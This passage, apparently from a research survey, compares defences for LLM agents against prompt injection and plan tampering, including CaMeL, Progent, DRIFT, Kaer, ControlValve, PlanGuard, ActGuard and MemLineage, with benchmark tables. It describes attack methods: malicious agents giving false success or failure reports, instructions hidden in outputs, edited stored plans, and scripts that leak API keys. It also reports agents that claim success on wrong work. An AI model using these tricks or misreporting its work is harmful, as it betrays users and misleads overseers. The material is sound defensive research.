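| Plan that can be updated, with injected instructions removed | 57.3% | 1.4% |

The fixed plan stopped most of the attacks but lowered task completion by 20 percentage points. Updating the plan recovered about three quarters of that loss but let a few more attacks through. Removing injected instructions then brought the attack success rate below that of the fixed plan.

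The 20-point loss is much larger than the 6% of AgentDojo tasks that supposedly need planning along the way. That share may be too low, or the planner may often have omitted steps or arguments it could have foreseen. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and a stronger planner might make fewer such mistakes. Fixed and updatable plans did about equally well on tasks with one or two calls, but the success rate for fixed plans dropped sharply on tasks with three or more.

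AutoDojo reports a broader test of five models on 57 of AgentDojo's bank, Slack and travel tasks. The first four columns of figures show task completion with no attack. The last column shows how often AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against an agent with no defence.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | Progent | DRIFT | Attack success, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 63.2% | 49.1% | 58.6% |
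| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 57.9% | 66.7% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 73.7% | 50.9% | 6.9% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 78.9% | 59.6% | 22.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 63.2% | 45.6% | 0.3% |

CaMeL lowered the task success rate by between 25 and 51 percentage points, and Progent by between 3.5 and 10.6. Progent seems to do fairly little harm to performance on short, predictable tasks, even though it lost most of the tasks in AgentDyn. DRIFT lowered the success rate more than Progent did with four of the five models, whereas Progent lowered it more on AgentDyn with GPT-4o. These are single runs, so small differences are unreliable. For instance, DRIFT's apparent gain with Gemini 2.5 Flash comes from two tasks.

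CaMeL's loss comes partly from its fixed program and partly from its policies, which also block useful work, as the bank tests by Garby and colleagues showed. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* describes a CaMeL payment rule that is too rigid about the recipient, who must come from the user's own request, and too permissive about the amount, which injected text could still raise.

### How far to trust the AgentDyn results

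Three features of the test affect what we can conclude from it.

Li, Wen and colleagues told every agent to finish its task without asking the user for confirmation, because agents often stopped to ask when something unexpected came up, such as a request for a one-time code. The instruction raises an undefended agent's completion rate, but it may also make the agent easier to attack, since the agent won't pause to check a suspicious step. In real use, Emma could approve the code submission. DRIFT would probably do better with a user present, because in its tests a question to the user counts as a refusal. The benefit to Progent is less clear. By default, its tests approve every proposed widening automatically, and a person can't improve on that if the model never proposes the right change. Tool Filter and CaMeL would gain little, because neither can add the missing step even if the user agrees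 to it.

AgentDyn also contains only tasks that need replanning, so its completion rates are not estimates of how a defence would do on a normal mix of work. Suppose a share q of an agent's tasks are like AgentDyn's and the rest are like AgentDojo's. With GPT-4o-mini, Progent lost 3.5 percentage points on AgentDojo and 40 on AgentDyn, so its expected loss is

3.5(1 − q) + 40q

That comes to about 7 points if q is 10%, and about 22 points if q is 50%. Neither benchmark measures q, which is probably low for an assistant that mostly answers calendar questions and high for one that deals with unfamiliar websites. A company could estimate q from records of its own agents' work, and would learn more from that than from either benchmark's average.

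The main results also come from older models. Li, Wen and colleagues chose these deliberately, because newer ones have probably been trained on the standard attack and would rarely fall for it. This choice makes the defences look more useful than they would be with a current model. Newer models also complete far fewer tasks with the defences in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of the tasks with no defence, 28.3% with DRIFT and 16.7% with Progent. GPT-5.1 completed 61.7%, 1.7% and 15.0% respectively. Both models are about a year old, so a current model might write better plans, but the results show no sign that the problem was shrinking.

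Hao Li led the work on both DRIFT and AgentDyn, which is another reason to be cautious about DRIFT's lead over Progent. That lead reversed with GPT-5.1 anyway. The shared leadership matters little for the finding that all four defences did badly, since DRIFT was one of them.

### What is left of the case for fixed plans

Fixed plans were most attractive when undefended agents followed a large share of injections. In AutoDojo's tests, the standard attack succeeded 58.6% of the time against an undefended GPT-4o-mini but only 0.3% of the time against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding CaMeL to Claude Haiku 4.5 left the rate at 0.3% and lowered task completion by 30 percentage points, so it gave no measurable benefit against this attack. Not all newer models are this resistant, and the same attack succeeded against DeepSeek-v4-Flash 22.6% of the time.

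A rough calculation shows how much this changes the tradeoff. Let v be the value of a completed task, h the harm from a successful attack, and a the share of runs in which the agent meets an attack. If attacks are rare, a defence is worth using when

h / v > (drop in completion) / (a × drop in attack success)

For GPT-4o with DRIFT on AgentDyn, completion drops by 23.3 points and attack success by 37.0, so the right-hand side is about 0.63/a. If one run in 1,000 is attacked, the defence is worth using when a successful attack does more harm than about 630 completed tasks do good. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, completion drops by 43.3 points while attack success drops only from 0.9% to 0.2%, so the threshold at the same attack rate rises to about 64,000 tasks.

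The second figure is very imprecise, because it depends on five successful attacks without DRIFT and one with it, out of 560. It also holds only if real attackers are no better than the benchmark's, which Li, Wen and colleagues describe as relatively weak against the latest models. When they tried attacks designed for AgentDyn's scenarios, the success rate against an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to 3.0%. If DRIFT stopped all of those, the threshold would be about 14,000 tasks. That is still a lot of tasks, but a company might accept it to protect a large bank account.

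Fixed plans also need to be compared with defences that don't use a plan. Ma and colleagues tested ROPE, which blocks a call if a sensitive argument, such as the recipient of a payment, comes from untrusted content. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE cut the success rate of the standard attack from 51.1% to 2.1%, while task completion fell only from 46.7% to 43.3%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, completion fell more, from 36.7% to 25.0%. Ma also led the development of ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable. *AgentWatcher* (2026), which presents a monitor that looks for injections, reports 48.3% completion and no successful attacks on AgentDyn. That result is for the standard attack alone, and a monitor that has to recognise an injection may do worse against an attacker who adapts to it.

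These results suggest that a defence can stop AgentDyn's attacks without causing low task completion. The main advantage of a fixed plan is still that it limits the agent's actions without anyone having to recognise an attack. This is most useful when the steps are few and predictable and a mistake would be expensive, as with a monthly payment to a known supplier. For open-ended work, a plan that can change during the task seems better, provided that untrusted text can't control the changes.

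Choosing between the two for each request would be harder than it sounds. Emma's request named the action, the repository and the new owner, so anyone sorting requests in advance would probably have marked it as safe to plan. This kind of mistake does little harm. The agent stops at the request for a code, the repository stays where it was, and Emma can finish the transfer herself.

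## Revising a plan during the task

Replanning means changing the remaining steps of a plan while the task is under way. According to *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (2014), a robot system called STRIPS already had a monitor in 1972 that recognised when a plan had failed and replanned. Nobody was trying to mislead that robot, but a language-model agent often relies on a web page, a tool or another agent to learn that its plan has failed, and an attacker may control any of these.

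*Architecting Secure AI Agents* gives the example of a user who asks for a chart of last week's sales. The plan is to fetch the figures from a billing service, but the service has retired and replaced the address in the plan. A useful agent would look up the new address and carry on. But ordinary software can't easily distinguish a genuine replacement from a risky data source unrelated to the task.

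*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that nearly all enforcement software responds to a violation by blocking the action, logging it or ending the task. Agent-C goes slightly further by replacing the single call that broke the rule. None of these systems revises the plan with new steps that obey the rules and still lead to the goal.

### Two bad ways to let a plan change

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) considers and rejects two obvious ways to combine enforcement with replanning. The first is to write a plan that covers every contingency, including every agent that might fail or have to step in. Such a plan permits so much that there is little point in enforcing it. The second is to write a new plan after each step, based on what the agents have reported so far. An attacker can then dictate the plan through a dishonest report, and enforcement holds every agent to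 it.

Mallick and colleagues' alternative, Kaer, is a system for teams of agents. An orchestrator divides the user's request into subtasks and gives each one to a specialist, such as an agent that browses the web or one that writes code. CaMeL is designed for attackers who can only plant text for an agent to read, but Mallick and colleagues assume that a specialist may itself be malicious, which could happen if a company installs an agent from an outside supplier. Specialists in Kaer can report a problem only by choosing from a fixed list of reasons.

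### How Kaer repairs a plan

A run of Kaer has five parts:

1. **A minimal first plan.** The planner, a language model, reads the user's request, a register of agents, and the capabilities that the user allows for this task. It writes a short sequence of subtasks. Each has one agent, an instruction, the capabilities the agent may use, and the earlier outputs it will receive.
2. **A gateway.** Every tool call goes through software that refuses any tool outside the current subtask's capabilities.
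3. **A failure reason.** An agent that can't finish picks one or more of 12 reasons, such as "capability not granted" or "information not found". Software supplies a thirteenth if the agent never answers. The planner sees the reasons but none of the agent's own words.
4. **A repair.** The planner can run a subtask again, reword its instruction, change its capabilities, give it to another agent, add a subtask, remove one, or change which earlier outputs a subtask receives. It can't alter completed work.
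5. **A policy check.** The orchestrator accepts the revised plan only if it passes the same checks as the first one.

Those checks require each subtask to use only capabilities that its agent offers and the user has allowed. A standing policy must also permit each agent's output to go to the agents receiving it. Every subtask except the last must produce something that a later one uses. A repair can request a capability outside the user's original list, but the user must approve it. Kaer also caps the number of repairs, so a malicious agent can't keep the team replanning forever.

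Suppose a user asks how much a company's revenue grew in the third quarter. The first plan has two subtasks: a file agent reads the revenue figures from a spreadsheet, and a coder calculates the growth. But the spreadsheet has no figures after the second quarter.

1. The coder reports a failure with the reason "input lacks required datum".
2. Kaer passes this reason to the planner with some standard advice, which is to start by adding an earlier subtask that supplies the value.
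3. The planner adds a subtask at position 2, in which a web agent looks up the third-quarter revenue. The coder's subtask moves to position 3.
4. The planner connects the web agent's output to the coder. Without this connection the plan would fail the policy check, because nothing would use the new figure.
5. The orchestrator checks the revised plan. If the user had allowed only file reading and coding, it would ask for permission to use the web.
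6. The web agent finds the figure, and the coder tries again with both inputs and its own notes from the first attempt.

Suppose the coder is malicious. If it could explain the failure in its own words, it might claim that running a certain script would produce the missing figure. In an example from Mallick and colleagues, the planner believes such a report, and the script sends the user's API keys (passwords for software services) to an outside address. In Kaer, the coder can send any combination of the 12 reasons (2¹² − 1 = 4,095 possible reports), but none of them can name a script.

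An attacker who knows the list can still exploit it. The coder may get the planner to send it another agent's output by reporting that an input is missing, and it can repeat this until nothing new arrives. Each attempt uses up one of the permitted repairs, and the standing policy still limits which outputs the coder may see. But if that policy is loose, the coder could collect a lot of private data through repairs that look reasonable.

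Kaer also enforces less detail than some of the plans in earlier sections. The gateway checks which tool an agent calls but not the arguments, so an agent with permission to send email can send it to anyone. A company that wanted John Doe's schedule to reach only John Doe would have to add a rule about recipients.

### How Magentic-One and ControlValve differ

Magentic-One, a Microsoft system, comes close to rewriting the plan from whatever the agents report. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes the plan as a hint that no agent has to follow exactly. At each step, the orchestrator reads the conversation so far, considers whether the team is making progress, and writes an instruction for the next agent. It also counts the steps on which the team seems stuck. When the count passes two, it reflects on what went wrong and revises the plan. This makes the system good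 at recovering from surprises, but a malicious agent can try to influence the orchestrator with every reply.

ControlValve adds two checks to Magentic-One's orchestrator. Before the task starts, a model writes a map of the permitted sequences of agents and rules in ordinary language for the instructions those agents may receive. Software enforces the map, and a second model judges whether each instruction obeys the rules. If a check fails, ControlValve can try a different agent, but only one the map already allows at that point.

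The model that writes the map and rules therefore sets the limits, and it has to do so before anyone knows what will go wrong. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* that if the rules are too loose, the security hole lasts for the whole task. If the rules are too strict, ControlValve will block steps that the task turns out to need.

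### The Cintra benchmark

Mallick and colleagues built a benchmark, Cintra, because existing ones contained either no attacks or none aimed at replanning. It has 14 tasks, each with an obstacle that the user doesn't mention in the request. In five tasks, a tool or agent fails or has limits, such as a shop's website that restricts requests per visitor. In another five, the necessary steps become clear only along the way, as when fixing one error in a software build exposes the next. In the other four, the data are in an unexpected place or format.

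There are also 14 attack goals, including replacing the user's task, ending it early, deleting data and running a script that sends files to an outsider. The malicious agent is always the one that handles files, because every task uses it. Mallick and colleagues ran each task five times without an attack (70 runs per system and model) and every workable pairing of task and attack five times (820 runs).

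| System | Attacks blocked, GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks blocked, GPT-5.6 Terra | Tasks completed, GPT-5.6 Sol | Tasks completed, GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 92.3% | 88.0% | 64.3% | 65.7% |
| Kaer with free-text failure reports | 75.7% | 76.3% | 74.3% | 60.0% |
| ControlValve | 69.8% | 80.4% | 54.3% | 34.3% |
| ControlValve without its written rules | 42.2% | 59.1% | 75.7% | 68.6% |
| Magentic-One | 35.0% | 47.8% | 91.4% | 78.6% |

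Kaer blocked the most attacks with both models and completed more tasks than ControlValve. The version that uses free-text reports instead of the fixed list is otherwise identical, so the list accounts for a good part of the protection. ControlValve's low completion rate is mostly due to its written rules, since it completed far more tasks without them.

Kaer's lead over ControlValve in completed tasks is less certain with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.6 Terra. With Sol, Kaer completed 45 runs and ControlValve 38, but solving one more task every time would add five runs. With Terra, Kaer completed 46 and ControlValve 24. With a third model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kaer completed 41.4% of the tasks, the fewest of the five systems, while ControlValve completed 54.3%. The two blocked almost the same share of attacks, 79.9% and 78.7%. Agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro often reported success when their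 work was wrong, and Kaer replans only after a reported failure.

Kaer solved the same eight tasks with both GPT models and rarely solved the other six. Most of those six required the planner to learn a specific fact that an agent had found, such as where the missing data were. No reason on the list can convey a location, so the restriction that keeps a planted script's name from the planner also keeps out the name of the right web page. A longer list wouldn't help much, because nobody can list every possible location in advance.

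The same team built both the system and the benchmark, so a test with obstacles chosen by somebody else would be more convincing. Kaer's list of failure reasons includes limits on requests, for example, and one of the tasks has exactly that obstacle. But the team derived the list from an earlier study of how agent teams fail, and Kaer's trouble with six of the 14 tasks suggests that they didn't tailor the benchmark very closely to it. The blocking rates also don't measure resistance to exactly the same attack. The malicious agent adds the same instruction to every reply against Magentic-One and ControlValve, but against Kaer it chooses between reporting success and reporting failure.

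### Attacks through a report of success

With GPT-5.6 Sol, no attack on Kaer replaced the user's task or ended it early. Against ControlValve, attacks replaced the task 61% of the time and ended it early 59% of the time. Most of the attacks that worked against Kaer did not change the plan. In one kind, the file agent reports success but hides an instruction in its output, which the next agent follows using that next agent's own permissions. In another, the file agent does nothing and replies "Done". This second kind worked in 34% of attempts against Kaer but never against Magentic-One, whose orchestrator reads the replies and detects that the work is missing.

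Some attacks succeeded because an agent falsely reported failure. If the file agent claims that it lacks a capability, the planner may give the subtask to the agent the attacker wanted. Mallick and colleagues count this as a successful attack, but it often seems fairly harmless, because the planner has simply chosen another agent that can do the job.

To catch false reports of success, they added an output check. After each reported success, a language model reads the output and judges whether it satisfies the instruction. If it doesn't, the model changes the report to a failure and picks a reason from the same list. A malicious agent may be able to fool this model, but this gives it no new influence over the planner. It can get its output accepted, which would have happened without the check, or get a failure reason sent, which it could have sent itself.

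Mallick and colleagues tested the output check against an attacker that always reports success. The check raised the share of these attacks that Kaer blocked from 86.6% to 96.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol and from 87.0% to 96.8% with GPT-5.6 Terra. The rates without the check are lower than the 92.3% and 88.0% in the main results because the attacker there could also report failure, which Kaer defends against best. An attacker who understood the system would have reported failure less often, so the lower rates are probably a better guide to how Kaer without the check would fare against a competent attacker.

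The check had little effect on how many tasks the two GPT models completed. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it also caught honest mistakes, which raised the number of completed runs from 29 to 38 out of 70, matching ControlValve.

### When to repair, replan or give up

Kaer limits how a plan can change, but its planner has no explicit way to weigh a small repair against a completely new plan. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) proposes a mathematical theory of that choice. Tewari works at an investment firm that focuses on AI. The results come from proofs and computer calculations, with no tests on real agents.

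The theory starts with a plan that has n steps left when something breaks. Let d be the share of those steps that are broken or depend on a broken one. The agent has three options:

- Repair: V − L(d) − c(d) − σ·n·r(d)
- Replan: V − C − σ·n·R
- Abandon: W

V is the value of finishing the task with the best plan now available, and W is the value of the best alternative, such as handing the task to a person. Repairing a plan with damage d uses resources worth c(d) and leaves a plan that is worse than the best one by L(d). Both amounts grow with d. Making a new plan uses resources worth C, however large the damage is. A repair changes a share r(d) of the steps, and a new plan changes a share R.

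The remaining symbol, σ, is the penalty for changing one step of the plan. Other people may have approved the plan or arranged their own work around it, so they have something to check or rearrange after each change. Tewari proves that, under mild assumptions, the agent should repair the plan when d is below a threshold and replan when it is above. If a new plan is worth less than W, the agent should never replan. It should repair the plan while repairing is worth more than W, and otherwise abandon the task.

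Suppose a company event has a 30-step plan, and Tewari's illustrative values are hours of staff time. Finishing the event with the best plan is worth 40 hours, and handing it to a colleague is worth 30. Making a new plan takes 3 hours and changes 24 steps (80%). If half the steps are affected, a repair takes 2.6 hours, gives a plan worth 2.8 hours less, and changes 3.75 steps on average.

| Steps affected | Price per changed step | Repair | Replan | Abandon | Best choice |
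|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 34.6 | 37.0 | 30.0 | Replan |
| 50% | 15 minutes | 33.6 | 31.0 | 30.0 | Repair |
| 50% | 30 minutes | 32.7 | 25.0 | 30.0 | Repair |
| 90% | 30 minutes | 24.5 | 25.0 | 30.0 | Abandon |

In the first row nobody minds the changes, so the agent should make a new plan. In the second, it should keep a plan that is worse in itself, because the new one would cost other people 6 hours. The break-even price with half the steps affected is

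σ* = (2.6 + 2.8 − 3) / (24 − 3.75) ≈ 0.12 hours

or about seven minutes per changed step.

Approval also often takes a fixed amount of time. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system related to Magentic-One, the agent needs the user's approval whenever it makes a new plan. If a user rereads the whole plan after any change, a repair takes as long to review as a new plan, so the review gives the agent no reason to prefer the smaller change. A fixed review of 4 hours would also lower the second row to 29.6 for a repair and 27.0 for a new plan, which would make abandoning the task the best choice. Showing users only the changed steps would probably reduce this problem, because a small repair would then be quicker to approve.

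Whether to repair a plan or replace it also depends on the plan's structure. If all 30 steps form a single chain, a break at a random step affects 15.5 steps on average, counting the broken one. If the plan has three separate chains of ten steps, the average is 5.5. With the values above and no penalty for changes, a new plan is better when a break affects more than about 32% of the steps. The agent should therefore replace the plan after an average break in the single chain (52%) and repair it after an average break in one of the three chains (18%).

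Language models are reducing the effort needed to make a plan. Tewari finds that if that effort fell to zero, and σ were also zero, an agent should replan after every disturbance, however small. The only reason to keep a plan would then be that other people depend on it. An agent won't take that into account unless its developers tell it to, so Tewari recommends giving it an explicit penalty for each change. With such penalties, an agent will sometimes be right to continue with a plan it would never choose afresh. But a plan that has been repaired many times may get harder to work with, and then it can be worth starting again.

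### How well the theory fits the evidence

Tewari compares the theory with a test of travel-planning agents. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made flights, hotels or attractions unavailable in itineraries that a traveller had already accepted. The test had 500 cases with one disruption, 125 of them unsolvable, and 200 solvable cases with two or three disruptions at once. All the results in the table are from Gemini 3.8 Flash, except those for the repair method, which uses no language model.

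| Method | Success, one disruption | Itinerary kept | Success, several disruptions | Itinerary kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New plan | 97.0% | 65% | 93.0% | 57% |
| Repair | 96.8% | 93% | 89.0% | 87% |
| Local edits by a model | 87.8% | 93% | 67.0% | 86% |

Success in the first column includes recognising that a case has no solution. The shares of the itinerary kept are averages over successful revisions.

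This looks like the pattern Tewari predicts. Repair and replanning do equally well when the damage is small, and replanning does better when it is larger. But the lead is only eight cases out of 200, and the repair method ran out of time on 12, so the five-minute limit could account for all of it. The replanning software also had no instruction to preserve the old itinerary. A planner that tried to might keep much more than 57%, which would weaken the theory's case for repair.

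Tewari's model has no attacker either. It assumes that the agent knows how much of the plan has failed, or can use resources to find out, while in Cintra the report of a failure may be a lie. The penalty on changes is also a poor substitute for a security check, because it counts every changed step equally. Replacing John Doe's address with a stranger's changes one step, so it is among the repairs with the smallest penalties.

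## Plans altered after they were written

An outsider who wants John Doe's schedule may be able to get it without misleading the planner, by editing the plan where the agent stores it. This is called plan injection. Unlike prompt injection, it doesn't depend on the model mistaking outside text for an instruction. The agent still follows its plan, but the outsider is now the plan's author. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey about robots, similarly distinguishes changing a plan directly from changing it through the planner's prompt or sensors.

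Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Context manipulation attacks*. They found that two web agents often acted on altered plans or memories, even with defences that stopped most simple prompt injections. Those defences are instructions to distrust outside text, but an agent normally has no reason to distrust its own plan.

If someone replaces John's address with a stranger's in a strictly enforced plan, the enforcement software will block an email to John and allow one to the stranger. Anyone who can edit the plan therefore has much the same power as someone who can edit that software, at least over the tools the agent can use. The plan needs the same protection as the software but may not have it, because, as Patlan and colleagues point out, agents often keep their memory on the user's device or with a third-party service.

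### What each safeguard can detect

| Safeguard | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted write access | An attempted change by anyone without permission | A harmful change by someone with permission |
| A record of who wrote each step | A step from the wrong author | A harmful step from the right author |
| A signature or hash checked before each step | Any change since the author signed the plan | Anything already wrong with the plan |
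| Comparison with the user's request | A step that doesn't fit the request, whoever wrote it | A change to something the request left open |

*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) combines versions of all four. Each agent's stored context has an owner, and software refuses updates from anyone else, so Alice's agent can't change Bob's plan. But Bob's agent may need to update its own plan, and the software can still accept a harmful update if an injection causes the agent to write one.

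A hash is a short string computed from a text, and in practice any change to the text produces a different string. A hash stored next to the plan gives little protection, because whoever edits the plan can compute a new one. A digital signature solves this because only the holder of a private key can make it, though anyone with the matching public key can check it. The software should check the signature before every step, since someone could change the plan halfway through a task.

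An old signature can also cause trouble. Suppose the company signs a plan with John's old address and later signs a corrected one. Someone who restores the first version has restored a plan with a valid signature. To deal with this kind of problem, Rajagopalan and Rao number each state of the agent's context and reject requests that carry an outdated number. They also link the states in a chain:

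Hₙ₊₁ = SHA256(Hₙ ‖ s ‖ r)

SHA256 is a standard hash function, s is the signature on a tool call, r is the call's result, and ‖ joins the texts. Changing an earlier result changes every later hash, so an edit in the middle of the record is easy to detect. *Auditable Agents* (2026) found that only two of the approaches it surveyed had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

The last safeguard attaches the user's original request to each instruction that an agent derives, and a model can score how far the instruction has drifted from the request. The attached copy needs protection too, or an attacker could change it along with the instruction. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a certificate that contains a hash of the request, limits on what the agent may do, and an expiry date. Software checks the agent's calls against the certificate.

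Rajagopalan and Rao report detecting 100% of attacks in six categories with no false alarms. They describe one representative attack per category and leave the full evaluation for later, so the result is weak evidence of how well the system would work against a determined attacker. Rajagopalan also works for a company that sells agent security.

### When the agent signs something it shouldn't have written

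A legitimate revision changes a plan's hash just as tampering does, so the software needs a rule for who may sign a revised plan. Letting the agent sign is convenient, but if it signs everything it writes, a valid signature shows only that the agent wrote the text. The agent may have taken the idea from a stranger's web page.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, ran three scripted attacks on an agent's memory. Signatures alone stopped only the one in which an unregistered writer added the entries. In the other two, the harmful entries carried the agent's own valid signature. MemLineage stopped all three by also recording which earlier texts influenced each entry. If an agent summarises a stranger's document, the summary remains marked as untrusted in later sessions. The agent can still read it, but software blocks sensitive calls that rely on it, such as sending an email.

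The scripted tests show that the mechanism works as designed, but they involve no live model. In a small test with GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent made the unauthorised call in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage.

The hard part is deciding what influenced what. The simplest version of MemLineage counts every text the model had in view, which is cautious but marks many harmless entries as untrusted. Another version asks a second model to score each text's influence from 0 to 1 and ignores scores at or below a threshold. Suppose an agent summarises a stranger's document, then summarises the summary, and so on. In one schedule that Ouyang and Hou use, the first link scores 0.9 and each later link scores 70% of the one before:

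0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31, 0.22

With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth summary loses its mark and counts as trusted. A plan could lose the record of its origins in the same way if an agent revises it many times.

Records of where entries came from also help after an attack. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) compared seven ways of cleaning a memory store that contained 30 planted entries. On its scale, doing nothing and deleting everything both score zero. Removing all entries from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64, while software that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036. No automatic method could remove a harmful instruction from an otherwise legitimate entry without losing the useful part.

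### PlanGuard's reference plan

Comparing an agent's actions with the user's request can catch a harmful step even if the records and signatures look fine. Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, do this with an isolated planner, which reads only the request and the tool descriptions, much as CaMeL's planner does. It lists the calls it expects, with their arguments. The agent then works normally, reading whatever it needs, and software compares each call with the list before running it:

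- If the call matches one on the list exactly, it runs.
- If the tool isn't on the list, the software blocks the call.
- If the tool is on the list but the arguments differ, a second model reviews the call.

The third case covers deviations that may be legitimate, such as the agent writing a date as "lastweek" when the planner wrote "last_week". The reviewing model receives the request, the reference plan, the proposed call and the agent's stated reason for it. It allows the call if the difference is harmless and blocks it if the call no longer does what the user wanted.

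Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on the 1,054 prompt-injection cases in InjecAgent, using DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, planner and reviewer. The undefended agent carried out 72.8% of the attacks, but its instructions were to obey any command in a tool's output, which made this rate artificially high. PlanGuard reduced the rate to zero and wrongly flagged 1.49% of legitimate cases.

The first two rules and a ban on all other deviations also stopped every attack, but caused false alarms in 27% of one group of cases and 38% of the other. With the reviewer, these rates fell to 0.97% and 3.28%, so its benefit in this test was fewer mistaken refusals. The test is weaker evidence of how well the reviewer recognises a malicious argument, because InjecAgent's attacks mostly need a tool that the user's task doesn't, and the software can block those tools by name.

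Gong and Deng did not test altered plans, but the method should catch some of them. Suppose a user asks for the schedule to go to `john.doe@company.com`, and an outsider then edits the agent's stored plan:

| Change to the stored plan | PlanGuard's likely response |
|---|---|
| Adds a call to delete a file | Blocks it, because the tool isn't on the reference list |
| Replaces John's address with a stranger's | Sends the email to the reviewer, which should block it |
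| Removes a step | Doesn't notice, because every remaining call matches the list |

Removing a step could be serious in a company's procedure, where the missing step might be an identity check. PlanGuard checks only the calls an agent makes, and its list doesn't set their order. A signature would reveal the missing step at once.

PlanGuard also has trouble when the request leaves out details. If a user says "Pay the bill in the email", the plan can include a payment but can't specify the recipient or the amount. The reviewer then has no trusted value to compare with the agent's, so an altered account number could pass the review.

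Using one model for every role may also be a weakness, because the planner and reviewer may share the agent's blind spots. For models with such blind spots in *PlanFlip* (2026), having the same model check the plan against the original goal caught at most 25% of altered plans, while comparing the plan with a different model's plan caught at least 71%.

### ActGuard's short-range predictions

PlanGuard's list comes from the request alone, so it can be too rigid for tasks like Emma's repository transfer, in which the agent learns only later that it needs a code from her inbox. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much shorter prediction. Each time the agent chooses an action, it also names one to three tools it might use next. These predictions change as the task unfolds, and the agent may use a tool that isn't among them.

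An unexpected tool leads to an investigation. ActGuard finds the passages in earlier tool results that seem most relevant to the proposed call, then hides each one in turn to see how the model's preferences change. Leaving out an adjustment for the length of tool names, a passage's score is

Δ = ln(p / p′) − ln(q / q′)

Here p is the probability of the unexpected tool, q is the probability of the most likely predicted tool, and p′ and q′ are the same probabilities with the passage hidden. Suppose hiding a passage lowers the unexpected tool's probability from 0.6 to 0.1 and raises the predicted tool's from 0.2 to 0.7. Then Δ = ln 6 − ln(2/7) ≈ 3.0, so the passage strongly shifted probability toward the unexpected tool.

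A high score doesn't prove an attack, since a genuine request for a one-time code would also score high. Any passage that scores above zero therefore goes to another model, which judges whether it is an injected instruction. If so, ActGuard hides the passage and asks the agent to choose again. Otherwise the call runs.

When the agent uses a predicted tool, ActGuard checks where the arguments came from, because an expected email could still go to the wrong person. Without this check, the attack success rate on AgentDyn's daily-life tasks rose from 3.0% to 24.5%.

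The predictions would make a very poor strict list. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, they covered the next tool 65.9% of the time. If software refused every other tool and misses were independent, an agent would get through seven steps only about 5% of the time (0.659⁷ ≈ 0.05). Used as a reason to investigate, the same predictions did much less harm to performance on AgentDyn:

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, ActGuard | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ActGuard |
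|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.7% | 48.3% | 51.1% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 26.7% | 14.1% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0% | 60.0% | 5.4% | 0% |

DRIFT completed 18.3%, 18.3% and 33.9% of the tasks with the same three models. The large gain with Gemini 2.5 Flash is doubtful, because Ma and colleagues found that the model completed 36.7% of AgentDyn's tasks without a defense. The results with the other two models are more convincing and suggest that ActGuard suits open-ended work much better than a fixed plan does.

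ActGuard is probably a poor defence against plan injection. It searches only the results of earlier tool calls, so it would find nothing suspicious if a stranger's address came from the stored plan. The agent that makes the predictions would also have read the altered plan, so it might predict the attacker's next step. PlanGuard's reference is more useful here because its planner never reads the stored plan.

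### Valid signatures on bad plans

A signature can prove that a plan is unchanged since its author signed it, but not that the plan was good. If the company signs a plan with the wrong address for John, every signature check will pass and the schedule will go to the wrong person. Rajagopalan and Rao say the biggest limitation of their system is writing the policies, a problem they describe as "garbage in, garbage out".

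*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) finds the same weakness in RoboGuard, a safety system in which a model writes a specification and software then enforces it. If the model leaves out a hazard, no later step catches the omission, and signing the specification would not correct it.

Ouyang and Hou assume that attackers can't read the private signing keys or modify the program that checks entries. An attacker who could do either might sign a harmful plan or make the program accept one. This is another reason to keep the signing key away from the agent, because an agent under an attacker's influence could use it to approve its own changes.

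Judging whether a plan is safe is harder to automate than checking a signature. An unrelated system for robots, also called *PlanGuard* (2026), uses a model to classify complete plans as safe or unsafe. Its larger version had an average F1 score of 87%, which combines the share of unsafe plans it catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The system could be useful for warning people before they sign a plan, but it still makes a substantial number of mistakes.

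## Plans a model drafts and a person approves

A signature can't show that a plan is good, so someone has to judge the plan before signing it. Many systems leave that judgment to the user, who becomes the plan's author by approving a model's draft. This protects users only if they notice what is wrong with a plan they didn't write.

### An experiment with six everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 online participants. An agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo drafted a plan for each of six tasks in a simulated environment. About half of the participants could add, delete, rewrite or split steps before the agent began, while the rest had to accept the draft. About half of each group then checked every action and could correct it, while the agent worked alone for the others. The four resulting groups had 60 to 64 people each.

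People in a pilot study had rated three of the tasks as riskier, and the drafts for these all had flaws:

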